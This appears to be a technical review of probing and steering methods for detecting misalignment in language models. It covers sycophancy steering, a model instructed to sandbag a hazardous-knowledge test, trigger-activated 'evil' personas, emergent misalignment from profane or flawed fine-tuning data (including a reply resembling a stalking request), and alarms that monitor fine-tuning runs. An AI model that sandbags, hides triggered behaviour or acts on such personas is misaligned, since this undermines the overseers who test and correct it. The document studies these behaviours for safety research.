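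Neither ablation nor steering is conclusive alone. Ablation can fail because the model stores the same information along other directions. Gilg and colleagues found several perpendicular probes that all tracked preferences, and the secret value in Jayabahu's game remained readable after ablation. Steering can succeed for the wrong reason, since a large push produces activations that never occur naturally and may damage the model. Researchers should therefore try several strengths, check that the text stays coherent, and repeat the test with random directions of the same length. Bedoui and colleagues reduced over-interpretation in several models by subtracting a direction, but the effect partly reversed at higher strengths, and they report no comparison with random directions.

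Genadi and colleagues used random directions as a control when they steered Gemma 3 4B against changing its correct answers under pressure. Without steering, 42.6% of answers were correct after a user's challenge. Steering the feed-forward blocks lowered this to 39.6%, while a random direction there raised it to 45.1%. Steering the residual stream, where a probe reached 99.6% accuracy, raised it to 46.9%. The largest improvement, to 53.6%, came from steering a small set of attention heads, the components that copy information from one token to another. A random direction there gave 42.7%, so the improvement seems specific to sycophancy.

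The attention heads that steered best focused on the user's expression of doubt just before the model replied. A plausible explanation is that these heads bring in the information and the rest of the network then holds many copies of it. A probe can read any of those copies, but changing one may make little difference. A probe can also detect well but steer poorly because its layer is too late to affect the answer, or because logistic regression has tilted its direction to avoid noise. A model can also carry information before it has learned to act on it, as happens with some properties before instruction tuning.

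Sometimes the behaviour has a different cause. Nguyen and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to underperform on a test of hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with their evaluation-awareness probes recovered less than 5% of the loss, but adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. They suggest that the model wasn't using its representation of being tested to underperform, which makes sense because the prompt had told it to underperform. Steering with sparse-autoencoder components recovered up to 25%, but a component for Japanese emoticons recovered 21.8%, which makes the results from the better components much weaker evidence than they would otherwise seem.

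The choice of outcome matters too. Bajwa and Poesio measured steering in two ways. For the first, the model read a transcript that did not show the behaviour and judged whether it did, and they recorded $D = P(\text{yes}) - P(\text{no})$. The normalised indirect effect is

$$\text{NIE} = \frac{D_{\text{steered}} - D_{\text{without}}}{D_{\text{with}} - D_{\text{without}}}$$

where "with" and "without" refer to unsteered transcripts that do and don't show the behaviour. A value of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that steering moved the judgement all the way to that for a genuine example. For the second measure, the steered model wrote its own reply and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10.

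For high stakes on real conversations, the strongest steering along the difference in means gave an NIE of 1.34, but the average score for the model's own replies rose only from 1.67 to 2.38. For sycophancy on arithmetic, moderate steering gave an NIE of −0.92, as if the transcripts had become less sycophantic, while the score for the model's replies rose from about 1 to 9.42. Coherence fell to 4.17, so part of that rise may reflect broken text. Each score averages only 24 replies, and nobody checked the judge against human ratings. But the two measures disagree enough to show that changing how a model classifies a transcript is different from changing how it behaves.

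A better detector can even steer in the wrong direction. On one deception test set, Bajwa and Poesio's logistic probe had an AUROC of 0.974, but adding its direction made the model slightly less likely to call the transcript deceptive. A worse detector can also have a larger steering effect. In Jayabahu's game, the probe fitted on both kinds of trial detected the truth better than the ally-fitted probe. But steering a Gemma 2 9B model along its direction moved the share of truthful answers to rivals only between 36.5% and 52.4% (counting trials where the value was 1), while the ally-fitted direction moved it between 16.1% and 92.9%. The ally-fitted probe partly tracks the answer the model is about to give, which may explain its larger effect. Since the steering was the same on every trial, it may also have just made the answer "1" more likely.

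A probe that fails a steering test can still be used just for measurement, but the failure means its measurements may depend on a correlation that further training could break.

### A score whose meaning depends on the persona

Even a direction that predicts and changes behaviour can mean different things in different contexts. Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful requests and paired each with a harmless one on the same topic. They inserted a reply fulfilling each request and applied their preference probe at the end of the reply. With the default assistant, the harmful replies scored 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones on average. When a prompt gave Gemma 3 27B an "evil" persona, the harmful replies scored 1.15 points higher.

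The words of the conversation explain only part of this. The team trained another probe on a text encoder's embeddings of the same conversations. Its gap narrowed from −3.23 to −1.01 under the evil prompt but didn't change sign. The encoder probe did reverse on true and false statements when a prompt told the model to lie. A different persona prompt did not reverse the preference probe, so a persona alone was not enough.

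The reversal resembles the one in Jayabahu's game. The default assistant's preferences largely coincide with what is harmless, so someone could validate this probe as a harm detector without noticing that it tracks preference. Under the evil persona they no longer coincide, and the probe still tracks preference, so a low score is no longer a sign of harm. A recklessness probe could fail in the same way if it had instead learned to detect answers that depart from what the current character would advise.

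The direction influenced Gemma's choices. When the team added it to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of another, the share of trials in which Gemma chose the first task rose from about 1% at the most negative setting to about 99% at the most positive. Random directions had no effect. Across six other personas, the average range was 5% to 95%. In open-ended answers, the same steering made the evil persona more evil, but the default assistant showed no measurable evil. The team chose the displayed range of steering strengths after seeing the results. The probe might also be tracking obedience to the persona prompt, but the fact that steering could make the model choose tasks that went against that prompt counts against this explanation.

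The assistant's probe was much weaker at predicting preferences across personas than at controlling them. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the assistant's and 0.243 with the probe's predictions. The positive correlation shows that the probe was not simply reproducing the assistant's preferences, but the predictions accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. Steering had no comparable effect on Qwen 3.5 122B.

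Most of these personas came from prompts, and personas created by fine-tuning gave mixed results. The team found similar transfer between versions of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to have different characters. But transfer was close to zero in both directions between the default Qwen assistant and a version fine-tuned to be a sadist. A probe that works on a prompted character may therefore fail on a similar character produced by training.

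## Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

To find out how fine-tuning changed a model's stance towards its users, researchers can give the original and fine-tuned models the same prompts, score both with one probe and compare the average scores. The change in the average score is called the projection shift. For a linear probe, it equals the distance that the average activation moved along the probe's direction. Because this direction comes from the original model, researchers must assume that it still represents the same framing after fine-tuning.

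A shift of 1.2 means little on its own. Dividing it by the gap between the average scores for reckless and careful responses in the probe's test data shows how large it is. If that gap is 2.4, the model has moved half the distance from careful to reckless.

Looking only at the fine-tuned model would miss whatever training weakened. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) lists the 20 internal features whose activation changed most in one fine-tuned model. Eight of them had become weaker, and none of those eight was among the 20 most active features after training. If fine-tuning made a model somewhat less cautious, that change could be missed in the same way.

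The shift also depends on which prompts are in the set. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, trained models on 500 malicious answers to questions that began with a trigger such as "persona: evil", mixed with 500 benign answers to the same questions without the trigger. Scores along a persona vector for evil rose sharply when the trigger was present and otherwise stayed near the original level. A prompt set without the trigger would therefore have given a shift close to zero. A prompt set can't include every possible trigger, but it should at least contain some prompts that resemble the training data.

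### New text and new readings of the same text

At the last token of the prompt, both models have processed the same text, so any shift in the probe score there comes from the changed weights. Scores averaged over the response are harder to interpret because the fine-tuned model writes different text and may also compute different activations for the same text.

Researchers can separate these two effects by having each model read the other's responses. Let $s(M, y)$ be the score of text $y$ when model $M$ reads it, and let $y_0$ and $y_1$ be the responses of the original and the fine-tuned model. Here are some invented scores on a recklessness probe:

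| Text | Read by the original model | Read by the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's response, $y_0$ | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Fine-tuned model's response, $y_1$ | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The total shift is $1.4 - 0.2 = 1.2$. It splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{s(\text{original}, y_1) - s(\text{original}, y_0)}_{\text{text: } 0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7} + \underbrace{s(\text{tuned}, y_1) - s(\text{original}, y_1)}_{\text{representation: } 1.4 - 0.9 = 0.5}$$

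This is simple arithmetic rather than an established method, and the answer depends on the order. The calculation above changes the text first. Changing the reader first gives $0.3 - 0.2 = 0.1$ for the representation and $1.4 - 0.3 = 1.1$ for the text. The results differ because fine-tuning changed the reading of $y_1$ more than the reading of $y_0$. Researchers can report all four scores, or average the two orders, which gives 0.9 for the text and 0.3 for the representation.

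The four scores also help to rule out the possibility that fine-tuning just added a constant to every activation. That would have raised both texts' scores by the same amount, but the score for $y_0$ rose by 0.1 and the score for $y_1$ by 0.5, so a constant can account for at most 0.1.

The text part can be computed from the original model's activations alone, and a careful human reader should usually be able to see the same change in the responses. But the original model would rarely have written $y_1$ itself, and a probe may respond to that improbability. The representation part is the information a probe adds beyond what a reader can get from the responses. It could mean that the fine-tuned model is more disposed to be reckless, or that the direction no longer measures what it did before.

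### Persona vectors before and after training

Chen and colleagues, who developed the persona-vector recipe, also used the vectors to study fine-tuning. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, include their training sets in a catalogue of data from research on emergent misalignment:

| Subject of the training set | Approximate number of examples |
|---|---|
| Evil | 5,000 |
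| Hallucination | 5,000 |
| Medicine | 10,000 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 8,000 |
| Other maths | 8,000 |
| Political opinions | 13,000 |

Each dataset comes in two misaligned versions. Every misaligned answer has an aligned answer to the same prompt, so researchers can train a comparison model on the same prompts and change only the answers. Some datasets openly display a trait, while others contain flawed answers on a subject and no obvious trait.

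Chen and colleagues found that both intended and unintended changes in a trait after fine-tuning correlated strongly with shifts along that trait's vector. Before training, they also projected the training data onto the vectors to flag datasets and individual examples likely to change a model's character.

Su and colleagues applied the same kind of vector to new data. They had GPT-5 answer 6,000 questions each on health, careers and car maintenance as an "evil" assistant, and compared models trained on those answers with models trained on incorrect advice. In Qwen2.5 14B models trained on the health data, the evil answers caused larger shifts along the evil vector than the incorrect advice did, and GPT-4.1-mini rated the resulting models as more evil. Models trained on the incorrect advice gave almost no evil answers.

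That result is weaker than it looks because the scores came from activations over the models' own responses. A malicious response will probably score high on an evil vector whichever model processes it, so the text alone could make the projections agree with the judge. The same problem affects a second result, that successful jailbreaks scored higher than failed ones, because successful jailbreaks end in harmful text and failed ones usually end in refusals. Su and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. Passing the same responses through the original model would show how much of each difference came from the text.

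Data screening fits into the same notation. If $y$ is a training response and $y_0$ is the original model's own response to the same prompt, a natural screening score is

$$s(\text{original}, y) - s(\text{original}, y_0)$$

This is the text part of the split, with the training response used in place of what the fine-tuned model will later write. It takes little compute because it requires no training. But it can't measure the representation part, and it can only be used to predict harm that leaves some trace in the training responses. For example, code with a hidden security hole may score no higher for hostility than ordinary code, even though training on it can make a model hostile.

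Any confusion between framing and style in the probe also carries over to screening. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a probe trained on data in which profanity accompanied recklessness scored careful, polite answers at −2.23 and careful, profane ones at +1.17. If the original model is careful and polite, harmless profane training data gets a screening score of 3.40. Reckless but polite data, at −1.17, gets only 1.06, so the harmless data would appear about three times as dangerous as the harmful data.

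### The model that learned to swear

The sweary encyclopaedia answers in *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* are a real example of harmless profane training data. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the original answers on random Wikipedia topics. Two models checked every profane rewrite and were instructed to reject any that insulted the reader, disparaged its subject or added speculation. The author found a sample of 30 accepted rewrites satisfactory.

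The trained model then answered the questions from the original study of emergent misalignment. The first judge model gave 10 out of 100 to a sweary but friendly description of the Svalbard seed vault. The author tested the second judge on 500 rows drawn from the original answers, the accepted rewrites and the rejected ones. The second judge was still biased, but less so for answers that differed only in swear words than for answers that were generally gruff or cheeky.

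The author found 10 clearly malicious answers and 2 merely selfish ones among the 75 with the lowest ratings. (One surviving copy of the post prints the malicious count as "1075", evidently 10/75 without its slash.) Because the 75 were not a random sample, 10 in 75 is not the model's rate of misalignment. The comparison with the control model is also slightly uneven. The control was trained on all the original answers, including those whose rewrites had failed the checks, so the two training sets differed in size and topics as well as style.

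Two examples show how varied the low-rated answers were. In one, the model told a bored user, in much cruder words, not to be a coward about it, and then offered to help. In the other, when asked to name a wish, it demanded that the user track down a woman who had left the speaker. The first answer is rude but harmless, while the second sounds like a request for help with stalking. The author concluded that all the answers fitted the character of someone who swears a lot, and that even the harmful ones resembled ordinary human nastiness more than the cartoonish evil of other misaligned models.

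If the checks worked, the training data contained no insults to the reader, so the insults in the test answers suggest that the model learned more than vocabulary. The post also gives a simpler possible explanation, that fine-tuning only made swear words more likely, and any language model might continue in a rougher tone after one appears. It proposes testing this by having the original model continue the fine-tuned model's answers from the first swear word. If those continuations were just as rough, the representation part of the shift might be close to zero.

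Other evidence suggests that much of the harm in training data can come from how answers are expressed. Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, scored each token in flawed training answers by how much fine-tuning had raised its probability. They then trained new models while leaving the highest-scoring tokens out of the loss. Emergent misalignment fell 23-fold in Llama and 36-fold in Qwen, while leaving out the same number of random tokens had no effect. In Llama, the pattern of high-scoring tokens suggested that the confident expression of flawed content mattered more than its subject vocabulary. Confidence is partly a matter of wording, but it also makes bad advice more dangerous to the reader, so the finding doesn't clearly show that style is the cause.

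### Whether the swearing model went wrong in its own way

In a follow-up post, *There are at least 2 emergent misalignment directions*, the same author extracted vectors from several misaligned models and found that their directions formed separate clusters. The author took this to mean that profanity and other kinds of training data cause misalignment along different directions, and reported that steering tests and further geometric checks supported the result.

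A commenter objected that runs differing only in their random seed can vary a great deal, so single runs might produce such clusters by chance. The author conceded that every dataset except medical advice had only one run. Two groups had independently published models trained to give bad medical advice, and the models' vectors were nearly identical. The author doubted that chance could explain such large differences between clusters, but acknowledged that more runs would help. The author later withdrew a fuller write-up to revise it.

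The agreement between the medical models is good evidence that the medical vector is reproducible, but it doesn't show how much the profanity vector would change if the author retrained that model. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* doesn't show this either. It found almost the same pattern of change across three seeds ($r = 0.99$), but that correlation is for the size of each layer's change, not its direction. The profanity and medical models also came from different people, so their vectors could differ because of the training set-up as well as the data.

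In at least one experiment, the training set-up had a large effect on such vectors. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each to display a different trait. For each copy, they computed the average change in activations over 50 neutral prompts. All 276 pairs of changes had a positive cosine similarity, from 0.09 to 0.84, even when the traits were opposites. A single shared axis made up about half the length of each change. After they removed this axis, traits expected to be opposites were no more opposed than random pairs.

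Because these copies started from a base model, part of the shared axis may simply reflect learning to answer questions like an assistant. Whatever its cause, such an axis can shift the projection for reasons unrelated to the framing. Suppose every fine-tune moves the average activation by 3 units along the shared axis, and the probe's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with that axis. Every fine-tuned model will then score 0.6 higher on the probe, including one trained on recipes.

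### Why the comparison needs a neutral fine-tune

The remedy is to train a model on neutral data as well and subtract its shift. Hunter and colleagues measured the behavioural part of this shift by fine-tuning three copies of each of three models on data designed to elicit no particular trait. The neutral copies of Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.34 lower for caring about the user and 0.15 higher for complying with harmful requests, in standardised log-odds. Training aimed at other traits moved the same two scores further, by −0.99 and +0.56 on average. Across all 24 traits, the average shifts had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the difference between Qwen3.5-9B and its base model. Fine-tuning on almost anything may therefore undo some of the training that made the model a considerate assistant.

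Domingues and colleagues found much less change in their neutral models. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 harmful datasets, 12 of which had a control set with the same prompts and aligned answers. Models trained on the control sets showed almost no increase in misaligned behaviour. The two studies may not conflict. Hunter and colleagues used a learning rate 20 times as high. They also measured average trait scores, which can move while every answer remains acceptable, whereas Domingues and colleagues counted answers that fell below a fixed threshold. A probe score is also an average, so small shifts from neutral fine-tuning are likely to affect it.

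The choice of model that writes the neutral data also matters. In an earlier version of their experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary answers written by three other models. Its traits moved towards the writer's when the writer was Qwen3-8B (a correlation of 0.90) or GPT-4.1-mini (0.71). For Nemotron, the correlation was 0.38, no better than chance. If one model wrote the profane answers and another the neutral ones, the comparison would mix the effects of profanity and authorship.

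### An experiment to separate swearing from hostility

The profanity case calls for an experiment that measures framing and style separately, before and after training. Nobody seems to have published one, although it may exist under another name. It could run as follows:

1. Collect 500 questions and write four answers to each: friendly and clean, friendly and profane, hostile and clean, hostile and profane. Fit a hostility probe and a profanity probe to the original model's activations on these 2,000 answers. On unseen topics, the average hostility score should be the same for clean and profane answers, and the average profanity score should be the same for friendly and hostile ones.
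2. Take 2,000 factual answers on other topics and have a single model rewrite each in three ways: in neutral wording, with friendly swearing, and with contempt for the reader but no swearing.
3. Fine-tune the original model on each version with five random seeds, which gives 15 models.
4. Give all 15 models and the original the same prompts, some about encyclopaedia topics and some unrelated to the training data. Record both probe scores at the last prompt token, and record all four combinations of text and reader for the responses.
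5. Have people rate a sample of the responses for hostility, because judge models are known to mark down harmless swearing.
6. Report the shifts both as measured and after subtracting the average shift of the neutral models.

The profanity score should rise in the profane models whatever else happens. The competing explanations differ in what they predict for hostility, measured relative to the neutral models:

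| Explanation of the profane models | Hostility score at the last prompt token | Hostility of the responses, read by the original model | Original model continuing from the first swear word |
|---|---|---|---|
| They learned only to swear | No change | No change | Stays friendly |
| They took on a rougher character | Rises | Rises | Less hostile than the fine-tuned model |
| Swear words make the rest of the response rougher | No change | Rises | As hostile as the fine-tuned model |

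A fourth explanation is that any fine-tuning makes the assistant more hostile. The neutral models would then shift by the same amount, and subtracting their shift would hide the effect, so the results should also include the unadjusted shifts.

The clean but hostile models are a check on the probes. If their hostility score does not rise, the hostility probe has failed on fine-tuned models, and an unchanged hostility score in the profane models would be uninformative. The profanity score of the clean but hostile models should also stay level. If it rises while their responses remain free of swearing, the profanity probe is responding to hostility. A fourth training set, both hostile and profane, would show whether the two effects are additive, but would require five more runs.

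The existing evidence counts somewhat against the first explanation, since the original profanity model produced a few malicious answers and its control produced none. It can't separate the second from the third, because an answer written by a rough character looks much the same as one that turned rough after its first swear word. The score at the last prompt token would help because it comes before any swearing. A rise there would still need careful interpretation, since a model about to swear may represent swearing and hostility as more closely connected than it did before fine-tuning.

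The number of seeds limits how small an effect the experiment can detect. If the shifts of models trained on the same data have a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between two groups of five models has a standard error of $0.2\sqrt{2/5} \approx 0.13$. A difference below about 0.3 would be hard to distinguish from chance. Adding prompts makes the estimate of each model's shift more precise but doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. Domingues and colleagues make the same point about their confidence intervals, which cover the choice of test items but not the choice of seed, because they ran each of their 104 combinations of model and dataset once.

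The experiment should also include framings other than hostility. Domingues and colleagues scored eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately, expressing each change as a share of the room left for it to get worse, so that a rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5. They then compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the eight questions from the original study. In the typical pair, the largest difference in any behaviour was 0.28, compared with about 0.07 from measurement noise alone. Fine-tuning on insecure code gave an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on those eight questions but increased discrimination by 0.18. A profane model could likewise become more reckless or less honest with no change in hostility, so the crossed set should include a probe for each framing that the researchers would not want to change.

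## Following a fine-tuning run checkpoint by checkpoint

Comparing a finished model with the original shows what fine-tuning changed, but not when. If researchers catch a change during training, they can stop the run or return to an earlier checkpoint. Nghiem and colleagues built an alarm to catch such changes. At each checkpoint, it measures how far the model's activations have moved along seven directions and predicts how often the model would give misaligned answers, without generating any answers.

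### Seven shifts and one prediction

The seven traits are honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, the team wrote five system prompts that call for it and five that call for its opposite. They combined each prompt with 30 questions, such as "Should I invest all my savings in cryptocurrency?", and recorded the activation at the last token before the answer. This gave 150 activations per side, and the team used the normalised difference between the two means as the trait's direction.

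The model wrote no responses at this stage, so each direction separates two kinds of instruction rather than two kinds of behaviour. Some instructions also overlap. For example, one prompt for the opposite of power-seeking tells the model that it is "fully corrigible", so two of the seven directions are related by construction.

The team extracted the directions once, from the original model. At each checkpoint, the fine-tuned model reads 115 prompts, most of them ordinary questions on technical, ethical, emotional or casual subjects. If $\bar h^{(k)}$ is the average activation at the last prompt token at checkpoint $k$, and $\bar h^{(0)}$ is the same average for the original model, the shift for trait $t$ is

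$$\Delta_t^{(k)} = \frac{d_t \cdot (\bar h^{(k)} - \bar h^{(0)})}{\lVert \bar h^{(0)} \rVert}$$

This is a projection shift divided by the length of the original average activation. That length is 4.7 in Mistral 7B and 372 in Gemma 2 9B, so the division puts shifts in different models on a similar scale.

A random forest then predicts the misalignment rate from the seven shifts. It averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts checkpoints by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the honesty score fell by more than a certain amount. The alarm goes off if the predicted rate exceeds 6%.

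The team trained a separate forest for each model, which required checkpoints with known misalignment rates. To produce them, the team used LoRA to fine-tune four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters separately on insecure code, compliance with harmful requests, bad medical advice and school maths. Each run used 1,000 examples, with three runs from different seeds for each model and dataset. Saving a checkpoint every ten training steps gave 624 in total. At each checkpoint, the model answered 72 questions and GPT-4o scored the answers.

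The labels are noisy near the threshold between safe and dangerous, where a single answer can change them. If all 72 answers are usable, four misaligned ones give a rate of 5.6%, which counts as safe, and five give 6.9%, which counts as dangerous.

### Results on new datasets

The team tested the alarm on 468 checkpoints from runs on three other datasets: number sequences, risky financial advice and subtly wrong professional advice. The alarm missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones. The table compares the alarm with alternatives trained and tested on the same runs.

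| What the alarm reads | Regressor | False negatives | False positives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait shifts | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven trait shifts | Linear | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| Shift along an "evil" persona vector | Linear | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Shift along an "evil" persona vector | Random forest | 14.7% | 8.4% | 0.932 |
| Shifts along seven axes found from the data | Linear | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
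| Total distance moved, in any direction | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Training loss | Random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

In the second row, a linear regressor on the same seven numbers misses nine times as many dangerous checkpoints, so the method depends on more than the directions. The relation between the shifts and misalignment must be far from a weighted sum.

With the linear regressor, which the team chose using the calibration data, the persona vector flags most of the dangerous checkpoints but also a quarter of the safe ones. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using one direction instead of seven, because the persona vector also came from written responses instead of prompts, and the team measured its shift on 20 prompts instead of 115.

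Threshold placement explains much of the difference between the rows. The total distance moved ranks checkpoints well (AUROC 0.959) but misses 24% of the dangerous ones at the chosen threshold. A better threshold would help, but finding one requires labelled checkpoints from the new run, and those labels would make the alarm unnecessary.

The labels seem fairly robust. When Gemini 2.5 Flash regraded the final answers from all 36 runs, it put every run on the same side of the danger line as GPT-4o had. The alarm also agreed 96.4% of the time with a separate safety test that used different questions and a different judge.

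The test is easier than the number of checkpoints suggests, because 156 of the 251 safe checkpoints come from the 12 runs on number sequences, none of which became dangerous. The other 95 come from the runs on bad advice. All five false positives are among those 95, a false positive rate of 5.3%.

The new datasets also resemble one of the old ones, since bad financial advice is similar to bad medical advice. When the team left the medical data out of training and tested on it, the alarm missed 85% of the dangerous checkpoints in Llama and all of them in Qwen and Gemma.

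In a further test, they removed every advice dataset from the training data and added two others, one on extreme sports, which they class as reckless behaviour. The alarm then missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints in runs on bad advice. Without the extreme-sports data, it missed 68.0%, including all of those in Llama, Qwen and Gemma.

The method accounts for most of this collapse. A random forest averages the misalignment rates of its training checkpoints, so it can't predict a rate above the highest of them. Without the extreme-sports runs, Qwen and Gemma had no training checkpoints above 6% and Llama had three. Models also differ in how easily fine-tuning misaligns them. The forum post *Model organisms for emergent misalignment* describes fine-tuning nine Qwen, Gemma and Llama models on several kinds of bad advice. All nine became misaligned on every dataset, but the Gemma models much less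 so. A calibration set that works for Llama may therefore contain too few dangerous examples for Gemma.

### Alignment directions against style directions

Any seven directions carry more information than one, so the alarm might work equally well with seven unrelated to alignment. Nghiem and colleagues tested this with two other sets. One contained directions for verbosity, formality, technicality, humour, concreteness, warmth and creativity, extracted in a similar way. The other contained random directions at right angles to each other, with results averaged over ten draws. They used random forests and the same checkpoints for all three sets.

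| Directions | Dangerous checkpoints missed |
|---|---|
| Seven alignment traits | 1.8% |
| Seven mostly stylistic traits | 36.9% |
| Seven random directions | 43.9% |

(An earlier version of the paper, which drew the danger line at 5%, gave 2.2%, 32.7% and 37.4%.)

This is the most relevant result for separating framing from surface style. The stylistic directions detected harmful fine-tuning only slightly better than random directions did. If the fine-tuning mainly changed how formal or wordy the model was about to be, they should have detected it at least as well as the alignment directions. Removing the confidence and sycophancy directions from the alarm didn't change the share of dangerous checkpoints it missed, so the result also doesn't depend on confidence, the alignment trait that is hardest to separate from wording.

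The comparison shows that the alignment set contains useful information that the stylistic set lacks, but not that any alignment direction is unaffected by style. The harmlessness direction could still respond to a polite tone, because the team did not use a crossed design or remove the style directions from the alignment ones.

The random directions still flagged more than half of the dangerous checkpoints. A large movement in activation space has some component along almost any direction, and activations tend to move further in dangerous runs than in safe ones. The stylistic set may have flagged most of its cases in the same way, without detecting a change in style.

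The missing test is a run that changes style sharply but leaves the framing alone. Training on maths problems and number sequences changes the format of the answers, but it doesn't make an assistant swear or joke. Fine-tuning on the friendly, profane data proposed in the previous section would be such a test.

### Seven coordinates, not seven probes

Nghiem and colleagues treat the seven traits as a joint coordinate system for detecting misalignment, not as separate probes for seven behaviours. They warn against using the alarm to diagnose what has gone wrong, for example by taking a fall in the honesty score to mean that the model has become less honest.

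Their data supports the warning. In the earlier version of the paper, they gave the models 140 further prompts, 20 for each trait, and had GPT-4o-mini score the answers. They then compared the shift along each direction with the change in each behaviour across 593 checkpoints. If the directions worked as separate probes, each should have correlated best with its own behaviour. The average strength of the rank correlation was 0.27 for both matching and mismatched pairs.

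The shift in harmlessness correlated only weakly with harmless behaviour (0.08), as did the shift in power-seeking with power-seeking behaviour (0.04). The shift in helpfulness correlated more strongly with the scores for sycophancy (0.80) and confidence (0.83) than with the score for helpfulness (0.63). The behaviour scores may partly explain these results, since a model that deteriorates overall will do worse on all seven.

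Much of the overlap comes from a single direction in the seven-dimensional space, which accounted for 78.6% of the variation in the final shifts from the 48 calibration runs. As models moved along it, harmlessness and helpfulness fell and power-seeking rose. Some of this concentration is expected because the trait directions already overlap. In simulations with shifts of the same size in random directions, the main direction accounted for 54.5% of the variation at the 95th percentile.

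In Llama and Gemma, benign and harmful training moved the model in nearly the same direction along this axis, and harmful training moved it further. However, two Llama runs ended up equally far along the axis even though one gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the other 29.2%, so distance alone can't distinguish them. Their shifts differed on the individual traits, so an alarm that uses all seven traits can tell them apart.

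The alarm may not need all seven traits. When the team removed traits one at a time, using only the calibration data to decide the order, honesty was the last one left. An alarm based on the honesty direction alone missed 6 dangerous checkpoints (2.8%), compared with 4 for the full set. The paper gives no false positive rate for the honesty-only version. An alarm based on harmlessness, power-seeking and helpfulness missed 63, including every dangerous Llama checkpoint, although it had looked like the safest choice of three traits on the calibration data.

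It is unclear why the honesty direction succeeded. All the dangerous test runs taught models to give bad advice, which could explain it, but honesty was among the least useful traits for Llama and Qwen when the team measured each trait's contribution on the calibration data. A single direction can evidently flag dangerous runs without anyone knowing which behaviour it tracks.

### Drift without a direction

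The simplest way to monitor a run is to measure how far the activations have moved, regardless of direction:

$$\lVert \bar h^{(k)} - \bar h^{(0)} \rVert$$

This distance doesn't show whether a model has moved towards recklessness or better arithmetic. It works reasonably well in short runs because the harmful datasets happen to move the models further, but a longer benign run can move them just as far. When the team trained the four models on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, an ordinary instruction-following dataset, misalignment stayed below 6% throughout. Even the distance along the shared alignment axis, which at least partly reflects the direction of movement, caused false alarms at about 69% of these checkpoints.

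Giving the alarm the step number and an example of a long benign run helped. In the earlier version of the paper, an alarm based on the shared axis and the step number caught every dangerous checkpoint in long runs on financial advice. On Alpaca, it raised no false alarms for Llama or Qwen, but flagged 2.8% of the checkpoints for Gemma and 20.7% for Mistral. An alarm that used all seven traits did worse, flagging 93% of the benign Qwen checkpoints.

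An exploratory forum post used an undirected measure to look for small amounts of bad training data. Its author fine-tuned two small Llama models on medical advice of which 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% was harmful, and compared each resulting model with one trained only on good advice. The measure was the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the activations of the two models being compared, on the same prompts.

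With 5% bad data, the distance was 28% of its value at 100% bad data, and with 10% it was 45%. Judge models flagged a meaningful share of answers to the author's 400 open-ended questions only when all the data was bad. With prompts chosen to expose misalignment, they began flagging a meaningful share at 50% bad data. The author concluded that behavioural tests underestimate the risk from small amounts of bad data.

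The gap is probably smaller than it looks. Cosine distance is never negative, and it is zero only if the activations point in exactly the same direction. Two models trained on good advice with different random seeds would also be some distance apart, but the post gives no such baseline. The scale is misleading too. For a small angle $\theta$ between two activations,

$$1 - \cos\theta \approx \frac{\theta^2}{2}$$

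so 28% of the distance corresponds to about 53% of the angle. Either one bad example in twenty rotates the activations half as far as a wholly bad dataset does, or a good part of the measured distance is ordinary variation between runs.

The post also describes the models as drifting towards the fully poisoned one, but distance alone can't show direction. A low-dose model could be 28% as far from the good-advice model as the fully poisoned one is, yet lie in a different direction. Projecting its shift onto the line between the good-advice model and the fully poisoned one would show whether it moved towards the poisoned model, ideally with several seeds at each dose.

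The conclusion may still be right, since the "toxic persona" component that Wang and colleagues tracked is a directed measure and also rose when 5% of the data was bad. Researchers could test the seven trait directions in the same way on the models trained on small amounts of bad data.

### How much warning the alarm gives

In the monitored runs, the alarm mostly didn't go off well before behaviour deteriorated, although early changes at low doses suggest that it might. Of the 24 test runs that became dangerous, the alarm went off before the misalignment rate crossed 6% in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in 4. The median lead was zero and the mean was 0.4 training steps, with a range from 10 steps late to 20 steps early. The checkpoints were ten steps apart, so a shorter lead would usually not have shown up.

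The longest average warning was 10 steps, for Llama on the financial data. All five false positives came from runs that later became dangerous, so they could count as early warnings.

An alarm that gives no advance warning can still be useful if the previous checkpoint is worth keeping. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) gives some reason to expect that it will be. In that study, models learning to write insecure code had completed 93% of their learning of the task, on average, before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping in time avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of task performance. The researchers found those stopping points by testing behaviour at every checkpoint, so these results are what a perfectly timed alarm could achieve.

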